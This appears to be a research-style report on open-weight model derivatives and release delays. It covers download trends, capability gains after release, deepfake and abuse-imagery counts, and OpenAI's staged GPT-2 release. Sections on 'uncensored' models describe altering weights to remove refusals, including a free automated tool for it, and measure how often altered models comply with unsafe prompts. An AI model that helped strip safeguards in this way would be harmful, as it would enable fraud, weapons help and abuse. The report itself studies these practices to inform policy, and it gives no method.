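Laufer and colleagues also compared related models using the text of their records. Two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, so developers must be changing their models in similar ways. Some of the resemblance comes from tools that fill in the same text each time, but some may reflect duplicated work. For example, two teams might separately teach the same base model to hold a conversation, which would add two derivatives but perhaps only one useful improvement.

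The derivative had a different licence from its parent model in 15 per cent of cases, usually one with fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include Google's terms. Developers of derivatives often replaced it with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has that requirement. Some of these changes probably break the original agreement. A company that attaches conditions to its weights cannot assume that people using a derivative three generations later will know about them.

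Base models tend to support many languages, while their fine-tuned derivatives usually list one or a few, most often English. The derivatives' model cards are also about half as long as the parent model's. Someone who downloads a late derivative may therefore know little about what earlier developers trained it on or whether they tested it.

### Downloads, and the groups that repackage models

Counting uploads gives equal weight to a popular model and one that nobody uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to track downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because many come from software that fetches an old model automatically.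 For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use for anything else.

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, attracted thousands of people who made adapters for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from a fifth to more than half. This one release clearly brought in many new contributors, although adapters for different styles can accumulate without improving one another. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of downloads of recent models.

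Some of the most popular uploaders mainly convert other developers' models into formats that run well on particular hardware or software, and do not train base models themselves. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. lmstudio-community alone accounted for 16.4 per cent, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined.

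These groups matter most for large models, which few people can run unmodified. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, but the median had only 406 million, so a small number of very large models raised the average. Quantized models rose from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. Converting a model lets more people use it but does not usually make it more capable. The groups can use much the same procedure on each new release, so they have little to rebuild when a base model loses popularity. Merged models, the derivatives that most directly combine earlier ones, fell from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 1.4 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025.

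Even after this cleaning, download counts don't measure the number of users. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a research group may download the same file to a new machine every morning. Some people also get models from places other than Hugging Face. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so no central source covers all use.

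### Derivative counts in 2026

Qwen is now the most common base for derivative models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Counting every repository tagged Qwen would raise its total to more than 200,000. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It put the Qwen figure at 4.7 times Llama's, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives.

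The August report also put the number of new Qwen derivatives at roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the total grew linearly. Daily additions fell from about 0.18 per cent of the existing total in January to 0.13 per cent in July. If each derivative had led to more derivatives, the daily number should have risen, unless something else was holding it back. Even the constant rate may have depended on new base models, since Alibaba updates the Qwen family frequently.

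Hugging Face's totals for the two years are not directly comparable. Seven months at the reported rate would add 38,000 to 45,000 Qwen derivatives, at least as many as the whole increase since mid-2025. That would leave no growth for the second half of 2025, when Qwen was already the most popular base. Either Hugging Face changed how it counts derivatives or developers deleted many models.

Most derivatives also get little use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same August report, reports that 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes the least used models by counting only derivatives with more than five downloads. By this measure, Qwen's share still grew throughout 2025. The combined share of the five leading base developers (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and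 DeepSeek) also grew, even though many more organisations were releasing open models.

Qwen 1.5-0.5B, a very small model from early 2024, has the most derivatives in the Qwen family, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. It takes little computing power to fine-tune and is easy to run, so it is useful to companies with limited hardware, but also to students doing a first exercise and anyone who uploads models automatically. A single derivative of a large model may be more valuable than thousands of derivatives of this one.

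### How soon developers move on

In the ten largest model families that Laufer and colleagues studied, derivatives appeared slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-curve would be expected if news of a model spreads among a limited number of interested developers, or if those developers leave when a better base model arrives. Early growth on an S-curve can look exponential, so a few months of rapid growth after a release are not evidence of compounding. The ten families are also unusually successful, and a typical model may never have a fast phase.

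Major new generations of a model arrive quickly, roughly six to nine months apart according to Jamison and Yu (2026) in *Competing for the Future of AI*. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, found significantly higher turnover on Hugging Face than in traditional software registries. They also found that more popular models had more descendants, which could mean that developers choose well-known models or that good models attract both users and developers.

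Developers also switch between companies' models. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama. By September 2025, Chinese base models were behind 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, and Qwen had overtaken Llama in total downloads. Hugging Face (2026) adds that most of the new models trending in 2025 came from China or derived from a Chinese model. Developers who preferred an open American base switched to a Chinese substitute that was already available instead of waiting for an American one.

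Models stay in use much longer than they stay in development. According to The AI Wire, no model released in 2026 had reached Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded by August, and models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83 per cent of all-time downloads. Many of these small models sort text or images inside products that work well enough, so the products' owners have no reason to replace the models. Others may rank highly because of the automatic downloads that Longpre and colleagues tried to exclude.

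How much a delay reduces derivative work on a model family therefore depends on what makes the family obsolete. Suppose outside developers work actively on a base model until a better one appears, nine months after the first model's training ends. If the company publishes the weights three months late, outsiders lose a third of that time. If every company waits three months, the better model also arrives three months late, and outsiders still get nine months with each generation. The loss is largest when only one company waits, but that is also when outsiders can most easily work on a rival's model instead.

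### What survives a change of base model

When developers move to a new base model, they leave behind the weights of the old derivatives. Test results for a derivative also lose their value when people stop using it.

Developers can reuse data sets, training methods, conversion programs and test questions with a new base model. Jones and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the descendants they examined used Transformers, a software library that works with many model families. A developer who knows this library can apply most of the same steps to the next base model. Experience also carries over, such as knowing which kinds of examples improve or worsen a model.

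A hospital's developers might spend four weeks collecting and checking medical questions and one day fine-tuning a model on them. When a better base model appears, they only have to repeat the fine-tuning. If that model comes out three months late, they can use an older one and prepare the questions while they wait. They go three months without the better model's answers but lose very little of their own work. However, a data set written to correct a weak model's mistakes may not improve a stronger one.

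Developers of base models have become less willing to share their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 per cent in 2025. Without the data, outsiders can adapt the newer models but cannot retrain them with one source removed or train their own base model on the same data. More of what people learn from these models is therefore tied to weights that will soon be out of date.

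### Capability gains after release

A developer can test only the model it has, with the techniques known at the time. Other people may later get more out of the same weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure this in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023) by reviewing published results for five kinds of improvement: giving a model tools, writing better prompts, having it work through a task in structured steps, generating several answers and choosing the best, and producing better data for fine-tuning.

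They expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. If a better prompt lifts a model to the score of one trained with five times the compute, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Most of the improvements they reviewed had gains above five, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These gains apply to particular tests, and one cannot multiply them together, because two techniques may correct the same errors. The figures also come from models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their own products, so outsiders may have less left to gain from them.

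In a later experiment, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released four months earlier, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and it reached 57 per cent when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering. Tests of the released model on these problems would have shown about half the score it could reach with brief fine-tuning and longer reasoning.

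The solutions came from a stronger Google model, so the experiment transferred skill from a closed model to an open one and did not extend what the best models could do. There were also only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Still, the case illustrates both kinds of accumulation. The fine-tuned weights are useful only until better ones replace them, but the team published its questions and solutions, so other developers can train a newer base model on them.

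Tamura and colleagues studied a broader range of derivatives, testing how well the scores of a model's close relatives predict its own. In the Qwen 2.5-7B family, the relatives' average score correlated with the model's own at 0.61 on a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.43 on specialist science questions, but only 0.18 on a test of following instructions. They concluded that fine-tuning and merging change how a model follows instructions much more than its specialised knowledge or complex reasoning.

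That conclusion is based on 18 test models. In the team's larger experiment, with 200 test models from many families, the correlation was 0.37 for instructions and 0.38 for multi-step reasoning, so the difference disappeared. Neither experiment measured whether derivatives outperform their parents. The correlation could be high even if every derivative outperformed its parent by the same amount. Many derivatives aren't meant to be better in general. A quantized copy is only meant to be smaller, and the owner of a model fine-tuned for legal documents may not mind if it gets worse at other tasks.

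Many of these techniques also work on hosted models, but the provider of a hosted model can still act on what later tests find, which a developer cannot do after releasing the weights. Testing before the release of weights is therefore more useful if the testers fine-tune the model and give it tools, instead of testing only the version the developer plans to publish. They still cannot try methods that have not been invented yet.

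### What the base developer gets back

A company that publishes weights gives up some of the money it could earn by selling access. One explanation for doing so is that outsiders help it build the next model. Jamison and Yu tested this explanation with an economic model in which the owner of a base model first chooses how open to make it, and other developers then choose which base to build on. Their data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, including its licence and how much its owner disclosed about the training data.

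The quality of the next generation depends on three measured things. With the estimated numbers filled in, and leaving out fixed differences between companies and random variation, the equation is

$$q' = 0.51\,q + 0.0005\,E + 0.034\,\ln S,$$

where *q* and *q′* are the quality of the current and the next model on a scale from 0 to 1, *E* is the number of developers who built on the current model and *S* is the size of the next one. A hundred more outside developers therefore go with an increase of 0.05 in the quality of the next model. That is a large effect, since the median quality score in their main sample was 0.17. But the average model in this part of the data had only 24 such developers, which corresponds to about 0.01.

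If the estimate is right, derivative work compounds through the company's next model rather than through one derivative improving another. The company uses outsiders' published data, training recipes and fault reports to improve that model, and everyone who builds on it benefits. The evidence is weak, because the estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. A company whose research is improving quickly could also attract more developers and produce a better next model without learning anything from them.

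Jamison and Yu then compared the costs and returns of being slightly more open. They found that immediate returns covered less than half of the cost, so they attribute the rest to the expected value of better models and more users later. Of the four companies they examined separately, only Qwen had a clearly positive immediate return. This is plausible because its owner, Alibaba, also sells cloud computing to people who run the models.

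No company publishes what openness costs it, so Jamison and Yu inferred the cost from the choices companies made. They assumed that each outside developer was worth 2.5 units to the company and found the costs that best fitted the observed openness. Using those costs, they estimated the value of each developer at 0.03 units, about one eightieth of the assumed value. When they fed the new estimate back into the first step, the calculation was unstable. The division between immediate and later returns may therefore depend heavily on the starting assumption. The method also treats any openness that immediate returns cannot explain as an investment in future models, even if it resulted from government encouragement or researchers' wish for recognition, two motives that Meinhardt and colleagues describe in China.

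The model treats openness as a matter of degree and does not include a choice of release date. But if a company learns from outsiders until it trains the next generation, and generations are six to nine months apart, a three-month delay would shorten that learning period by a third to a half. Hosting the AI model during the delay would recover part of the loss, because the company could learn from how customers use it, though not from what they might have done with the weights.

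## Harmful derivatives and how long they last

People can also use a model's weights to make derivatives that its developer tried to prevent. Researchers have counted thousands of image generator variants that depict a real person without consent, and thousands of language models that no longer refuse dangerous requests. There is much less evidence about what people do with them, or how many would exist if developers had released the base models later.

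### Deepfakes and abuse imagery

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted deepfake variants on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Uploaders can tag a variant "Celebrity" to indicate that it generates pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024, 34,439 variants had this tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were adapters, which an amateur can train on a home computer. Uploaders use the tag loosely, for example on a variant depicting someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

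The first tagged variant appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month over the whole period. In total, 2,804 accounts uploaded tagged variants, and half of those accounts uploaded only one. The most active account uploaded 975, so banning it would have removed less than 3 per cent of the total.

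Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 were deepfake models, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Deepfake models made up 29 per cent of the Flux variants but only 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants. The difference may be partly due to the search, which found only variants whose names included the base model's name. Uploaders had less reason to mention Stable Diffusion when nearly everyone used it.

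The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that looks for child sexual abuse imagery online, counts illegal images and videos instead of models. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that IWF analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It also reports that many more open-source video models became available in 2025.

The overall total rose much less. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, it found about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all still images, and the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. That number rose again in 2026. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 still images in six months,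 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so these changes may not match changes in what people make. The totals also do not separate imagery made with derivatives of open-weight models from imagery made with other tools.

### Language models without safeguards

Developers train most open-weight language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or explosives. Other people alter the weights so that the model complies, and publish the result. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words that often mark such models and kept the models that generate text. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, about 0.4 per cent of the models on the site, with a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,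 had 38.4 million downloads alone.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 19 per cent for the unaltered ones. However, Sokhansanj chose the 20 partly because their safeguards appeared to have been weakened, so the result may not hold for all 8,608. The search words included "roleplay", which probably brought in models made for interactive fiction whose safeguards nobody had removed.

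10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) filtered its results more strictly. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, found 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5 to sort them. It discarded 30 per cent as false matches. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and a few hundred merges and data sets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

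The searches by Sokhansanj and 10a Labs used different words and started at different dates, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found about 11,000 such models by a third method. Following one label over time gives a better measure of growth. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face under the most common label, up from about 600 in 2024.

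10a Labs reports that people published about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025. Then a programmer released a free tool that automates the work, and the rate averaged about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had made at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. This is a form of compounding, but the tool works on many base models, so the increase does not depend on when any one of them is released.

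Many people make these models, but a few accounts distribute most of the copies. In 10a Labs' data, 61 per cent of makers had published only one model, while three accounts had produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies and one had produced 36 per cent. Five of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data received 60.6 per cent of downloads.

It is less clear how much the compressed (quantized) copies matter. 10a Labs argues that they make published models easy to run. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, and concluded that people mostly use the full versions. The 10.1 per cent is probably too low, because one account that specialises in compressed copies received 21.5 per cent of all downloads in the same data.

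### How soon they appear after a release

Flux provides the clearest evidence of how soon harmful derivatives follow a release. Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped that same month. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux adapters uploaded to the site that Hawkins and colleagues examined were deepfakes. Because the figures are monthly, they don't show how many days after the release the first deepfake adapter appeared.

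The record for Stable Diffusion starts too late to be useful. The model was already public when Civitai opened, and the first tagged variant dates from the site's first month. People may have shared earlier ones elsewhere.

For language models, Sokhansanj links jumps in the monthly count to major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023 and a Mistral model in October. Sokhansanj also dates Qwen2 to mid-2023, a year before Alibaba released it, so at least one of these matches is wrong. A jump could also come from people altering older models.

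People with the right tools can alter models very quickly. One account in 10a Labs' data altered models from 72 base families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. Many of those base models were probably not new, so this pace indicates how fast someone could respond to a release rather than actual response times. Neither Sokhansanj nor 10a Labs reports the number of days from each release to its first altered derivative, though researchers could calculate it from Hugging Face's upload dates.

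### What removal from a hosting site achieves

The Hugging Face account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of altered language models, about 11 per cent of those 10a Labs found. Its profile and models disappeared after 10a Labs had collected the data, and the company does not say whether the site or the owner removed them. Nobody can now download the models from those pages, but people who had already downloaded them still have their copies.

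10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere. This is likely, because Triangle104 repackaged other people's work and the originals were on other accounts. But 10a Labs did not measure how many of the 936 models remained available or whether downloads moved to other pages. Altered models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the distribution is uneven. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Some models may have no copy outside their maker's account, and removing that account would make them much harder to find.

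A few accounts produce most of the copies, so 10a Labs suggests that acting against those accounts would affect availability more than acting against makers. The effect might not last, because much of the copying is automated and someone else could set up a similar service. The programmer behind the automated tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case sites such as Hugging Face remove altered models.

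Civitai offers some evidence that screening can work. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse imagery and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. They could not see what people share in private, so screening may have led people to share some of these models privately instead.

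Rules have less effect when they are not enforced consistently. Hugging Face prohibited content showing people without their consent, while Civitai had no clear ban on models of real people as long as the sample pictures were not suggestive. Only 11 of the 3,872 Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face were deepfakes, compared with 799 of 7,119 on Civitai. But under the same Hugging Face rule, 186 of the site's 1,286 Flux variants were deepfakes.

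Derivatives that nobody removes can stay in use for a long time. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 30 per cent used one family of altered language models, mainly because Ollama, a popular service for running models on one's own computer, offers it by default. Ollama is mentioned in 43 per cent of the applications' descriptions, and downloading directly from Hugging Face in 14 per cent. Removal from Ollama would probably affect these applications more than removal from Hugging Face.

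### Estimating harm from the counts

Like the counts of ordinary derivatives, these figures measure availability. They can overstate use, since someone may download a model out of curiosity and never run it. They can also be too low, because one downloaded deepfake variant can produce any number of pictures and many variants never appear on a public site. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and their figures do not show how many pictures people made or shared.

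A variant trained to depict a named woman without her consent is fairly clearly meant for deepfakes, since it has few other uses, although not every picture it makes will be sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude". Civitai's rules against suggestive pictures of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags, so the share intended for sexual images is probably higher than these tags suggest.

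Altered language models have many more lawful uses. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and Samuel Hunter, who researches counterterrorism, told NPR that police might use them to simulate terrorist plots. Some users just want a model that does not refuse harmless questions. Complying with an "unsafe" prompt is not always harmful, either. One of Sokhansanj's test prompts, classed as unsafe because of Chinese rules, asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

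10a Labs examined the GitHub applications to try to get closer to actual use. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as malicious, for instance because their purpose was hacking or fraud. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16 per cent of all the applications were tools for processing documents. Few of the applications seem to be popular, as GitHub users had marked the average one as a favourite only seven times.

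The growth of these applications did not follow the supply of models either. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the increase began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. A fourfold increase in the rate at which people publish altered models therefore does not imply a fourfold increase in use, let alone in harm.

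Direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave help the person could not have found elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe they are.

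### What a delay would have changed

If Black Forest Labs had released Flux three months later, people would have started making deepfakes with it at least three months later. In the meantime, they would still have made deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, as they were already doing. The delay would have postponed only the extra variants that Flux made possible and any improvement in their quality.

Suppose Civitai was gaining 1,500 deepfake variants a month before Flux (an invented figure) and 2,400 a month afterwards. If uploaders kept to the same pace, delaying Flux by three months would have left 2,700 fewer variants on the site at every later date. But if the demand is for models of particular people, uploaders might have caught up within months of the release. Testing this would require monthly upload counts for each base model, as well as a similar model whose developer did delay its release.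 Hawkins and colleagues' data show the jump in August 2024 but include no such comparison.

With language models, delaying one release would probably have reduced the total even less, because makers switch to whatever is available. Chinese models were the base for 1 per cent of new altered models and copies in early 2024 and for 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's wide availability rather than to a preference for Chinese models. If Alibaba had held Qwen back, many makers would presumably have continued with Llama or Gemma. Their altered models might then have been less capable, which could matter more than their number. No study has compared the harm done with altered versions of stronger and weaker base models.

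A delay could also reduce harm if the developer used it to build safeguards that are harder to remove. In Sokhansanj's data, the share of altered models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent after March 2025, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but people who alter models may have found other models more useful.

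Early research on leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. NPR mentions evidence that filtering out content related to biological weapons makes harmful answers less frequent. Developers have to filter the data before or during training, so delaying release after training would help only if they used the time to retrain the model. Hawkins and colleagues expect filtering sexual images to help less, because people can easily add what is missing by fine-tuning the model on their own pictures. To find out whether extra time leads to lasting safeguards, researchers would need to compare altered versions of models released immediately with altered versions of models held back to improve their safeguards.

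## What earlier staged releases did and taught

Since 2019, several developers have published a model's weights in stages or some time after announcing the model. To judge such a delay, one needs to know what the developer withheld and for how long, how it used the time, what it learned or changed, and what substitutes appeared meanwhile. OpenAI's GPT-2 has the fullest record. Most later delays were shorter. Two ended in leaks, and several had no stated safety purpose.

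### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued text that a user typed and often stayed coherent for several paragraphs, which earlier models rarely did. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and a paper on the method, but withheld the training data, the training code and three larger versions.

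In February OpenAI said only that it would not publish the full model and would discuss that decision again in six months. It adopted a staged release in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts the wait for the full model at 264 days.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, OpenAI wanted time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. By August, according to its six-month update, OpenAI had recruited four research organisations, which studied both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the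 model, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models, for other organisations to use.

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

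A later Cornell survey compared the sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model, so research done during the delay informed the release decision. But staging by size can also make each step look harmless. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, and 0.65 of those points had already come with the August release.

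The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and produced synthetic propaganda for each. The team could use the full model before its release only because OpenAI had shared it with them. The experiment showed that such fine-tuning was possible but did not test whether it would give an extremist group much advantage over writing its own propaganda.

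Detection results were less encouraging. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from ordinary web pages, and it detected about 95 per cent of the generated text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. Accuracy has to be this high because most text is genuine. Suppose that 10,000 of a million articles are synthetic, and that a detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 synthetic articles but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct, compared with 91 per cent for a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate.

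Withholding the weights probably slowed some of this defensive research. Larger models' text was harder to detect, but training on it made detectors more accurate and more robust. OpenAI gave help with detection as a reason for publishing the full model. It had reduced the problem in May by publishing many of the larger models' outputs, which let outsiders train detectors without the weights. OpenAI acknowledged that people could also use the published detector to practise evading it.

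OpenAI also tested GPT-2 for bias in how it wrote about gender, race and religion, and put the findings in a model card. It called these tests incomplete and did not report changing the model in response. After nine months, OpenAI therefore had better information about GPT-2 but had not made the model safer.

### Copies of the withheld model

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The conversations were awkward because they concerned unpublished work and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach. OpenAI did reach Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, who had announced in June that he would publish his own copy of the full-size model. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, he decided not to.

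In its August update, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one. They had followed OpenAI's description to assemble a similar set of web pages, adapted another team's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their model had the same number of parameters as GPT-2, and they reported similar scores on most standard tests of text prediction. They argued that if they could do this, well-funded people with bad intentions could too.

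The other team's code came from Grover, a fake-news generator that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study how to detect such text. Like OpenAI, they had held back the largest versions of their model. But because both groups had published their methods, outsiders needed only money and some skill to build the withheld models.

The Brown model appeared 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withheld its own model for the remaining 75 days, even though a similar one was already available. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August and said it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

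That reason is about setting a precedent. In those last weeks, the delay could probably have protected only against people who would use OpenAI's model but not a less well-known copy. Before August, the delay restricted access more because the groups that had replicated the model had not released their copies.

### Whether the GPT-2 delay prevented misuse

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One explanation is that the delay kept a dangerous model away from misusers until people were better prepared. Another is that GPT-2 was never good enough to be worth misusing. Both predict little misuse, so the observation says little about which is right. Suppose an observer thinks them equally likely at first, and would expect to see little misuse 80 per cent of the time if the delay was useful and 95 per cent of the time if the model was harmless. Having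 seen little misuse, the observer should raise the probability that it was harmless from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} \approx 54\%.$$

Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from August, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If the delay had been holding back many misusers, they should have become active then or after the full release in November, unless defences had improved. The available detectors were still too inaccurate for OpenAI to recommend using them alone, yet no large wave of GPT-2 misuse came to light. This suggests that the model was not very dangerous. In November, OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely if the text became more reliable and coherent.

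OpenAI watched online forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Most of this discussion had died down by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its February announcement had drawn their attention to the model, so the warning may have attracted people interested in misusing it. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because intelligence agencies and professional fraudsters would be less likely to discuss their plans in public.

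An experiment in October 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest GPT-2 model, showed how easily generated text could pass for human writing. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a US government website about a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. When Weiss later showed people a selection of real and generated comments, they could identify the generated ones no better than by guessing. He told the government what he had done and withdrew his comments.

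Waiting may have been reasonable even though the outcome was harmless, because in February 2019 nobody had much experience with such models and OpenAI might have learned something alarming. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans. It did not say in advance what result would change them, such as a particular credibility score or number of incidents, so it is hard to tell how close it came to stopping.

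Outsiders built on the smaller versions of GPT-2 during the delay. Adam King made a website where anyone could try them, Hugging Face built a conversational demo, and the code-completion tool DeepTabNine appeared in July. Much of this work carried over to the larger versions because all four sizes had the same basic design. Researchers who needed the full model, for instance to check OpenAI's claims about it, had to wait or pay for a replication. Nobody has measured how much derivative work the delay prevented.

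### Whether GPT-2 set a norm

OpenAI also hoped that its delay would persuade other developers to think about misuse before publishing. Even if GPT-2 itself was harmless, the delay could help by building a habit of caution before a dangerous model existed.

OpenAI offered some evidence for this in its August update. Hugging Face had decided not to release a large conversational version of GPT-2, and the Grover team had adopted a similar staged approach. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it said matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 in size. DeepMind, then OpenAI's main rival, had discussed publication norms in connection with its own research. Leahy is probably the clearest example, since he had announced his release and then cancelled it.

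AI21's choice also shows a weakness of this kind of norm. If each developer publishes models only up to the largest size others have already published, the limit rises as soon as one of them publishes something larger. OpenAI raised it three months after its first release, and the Brown team and Salesforce never accepted it.

OpenAI's influence is also hard to separate from other motives. A company may keep a large model private because it plans to sell access, or publish a small one because few people can run anything bigger. NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019. The update lists this among the year's events but gives no reason why the weights stayed private.

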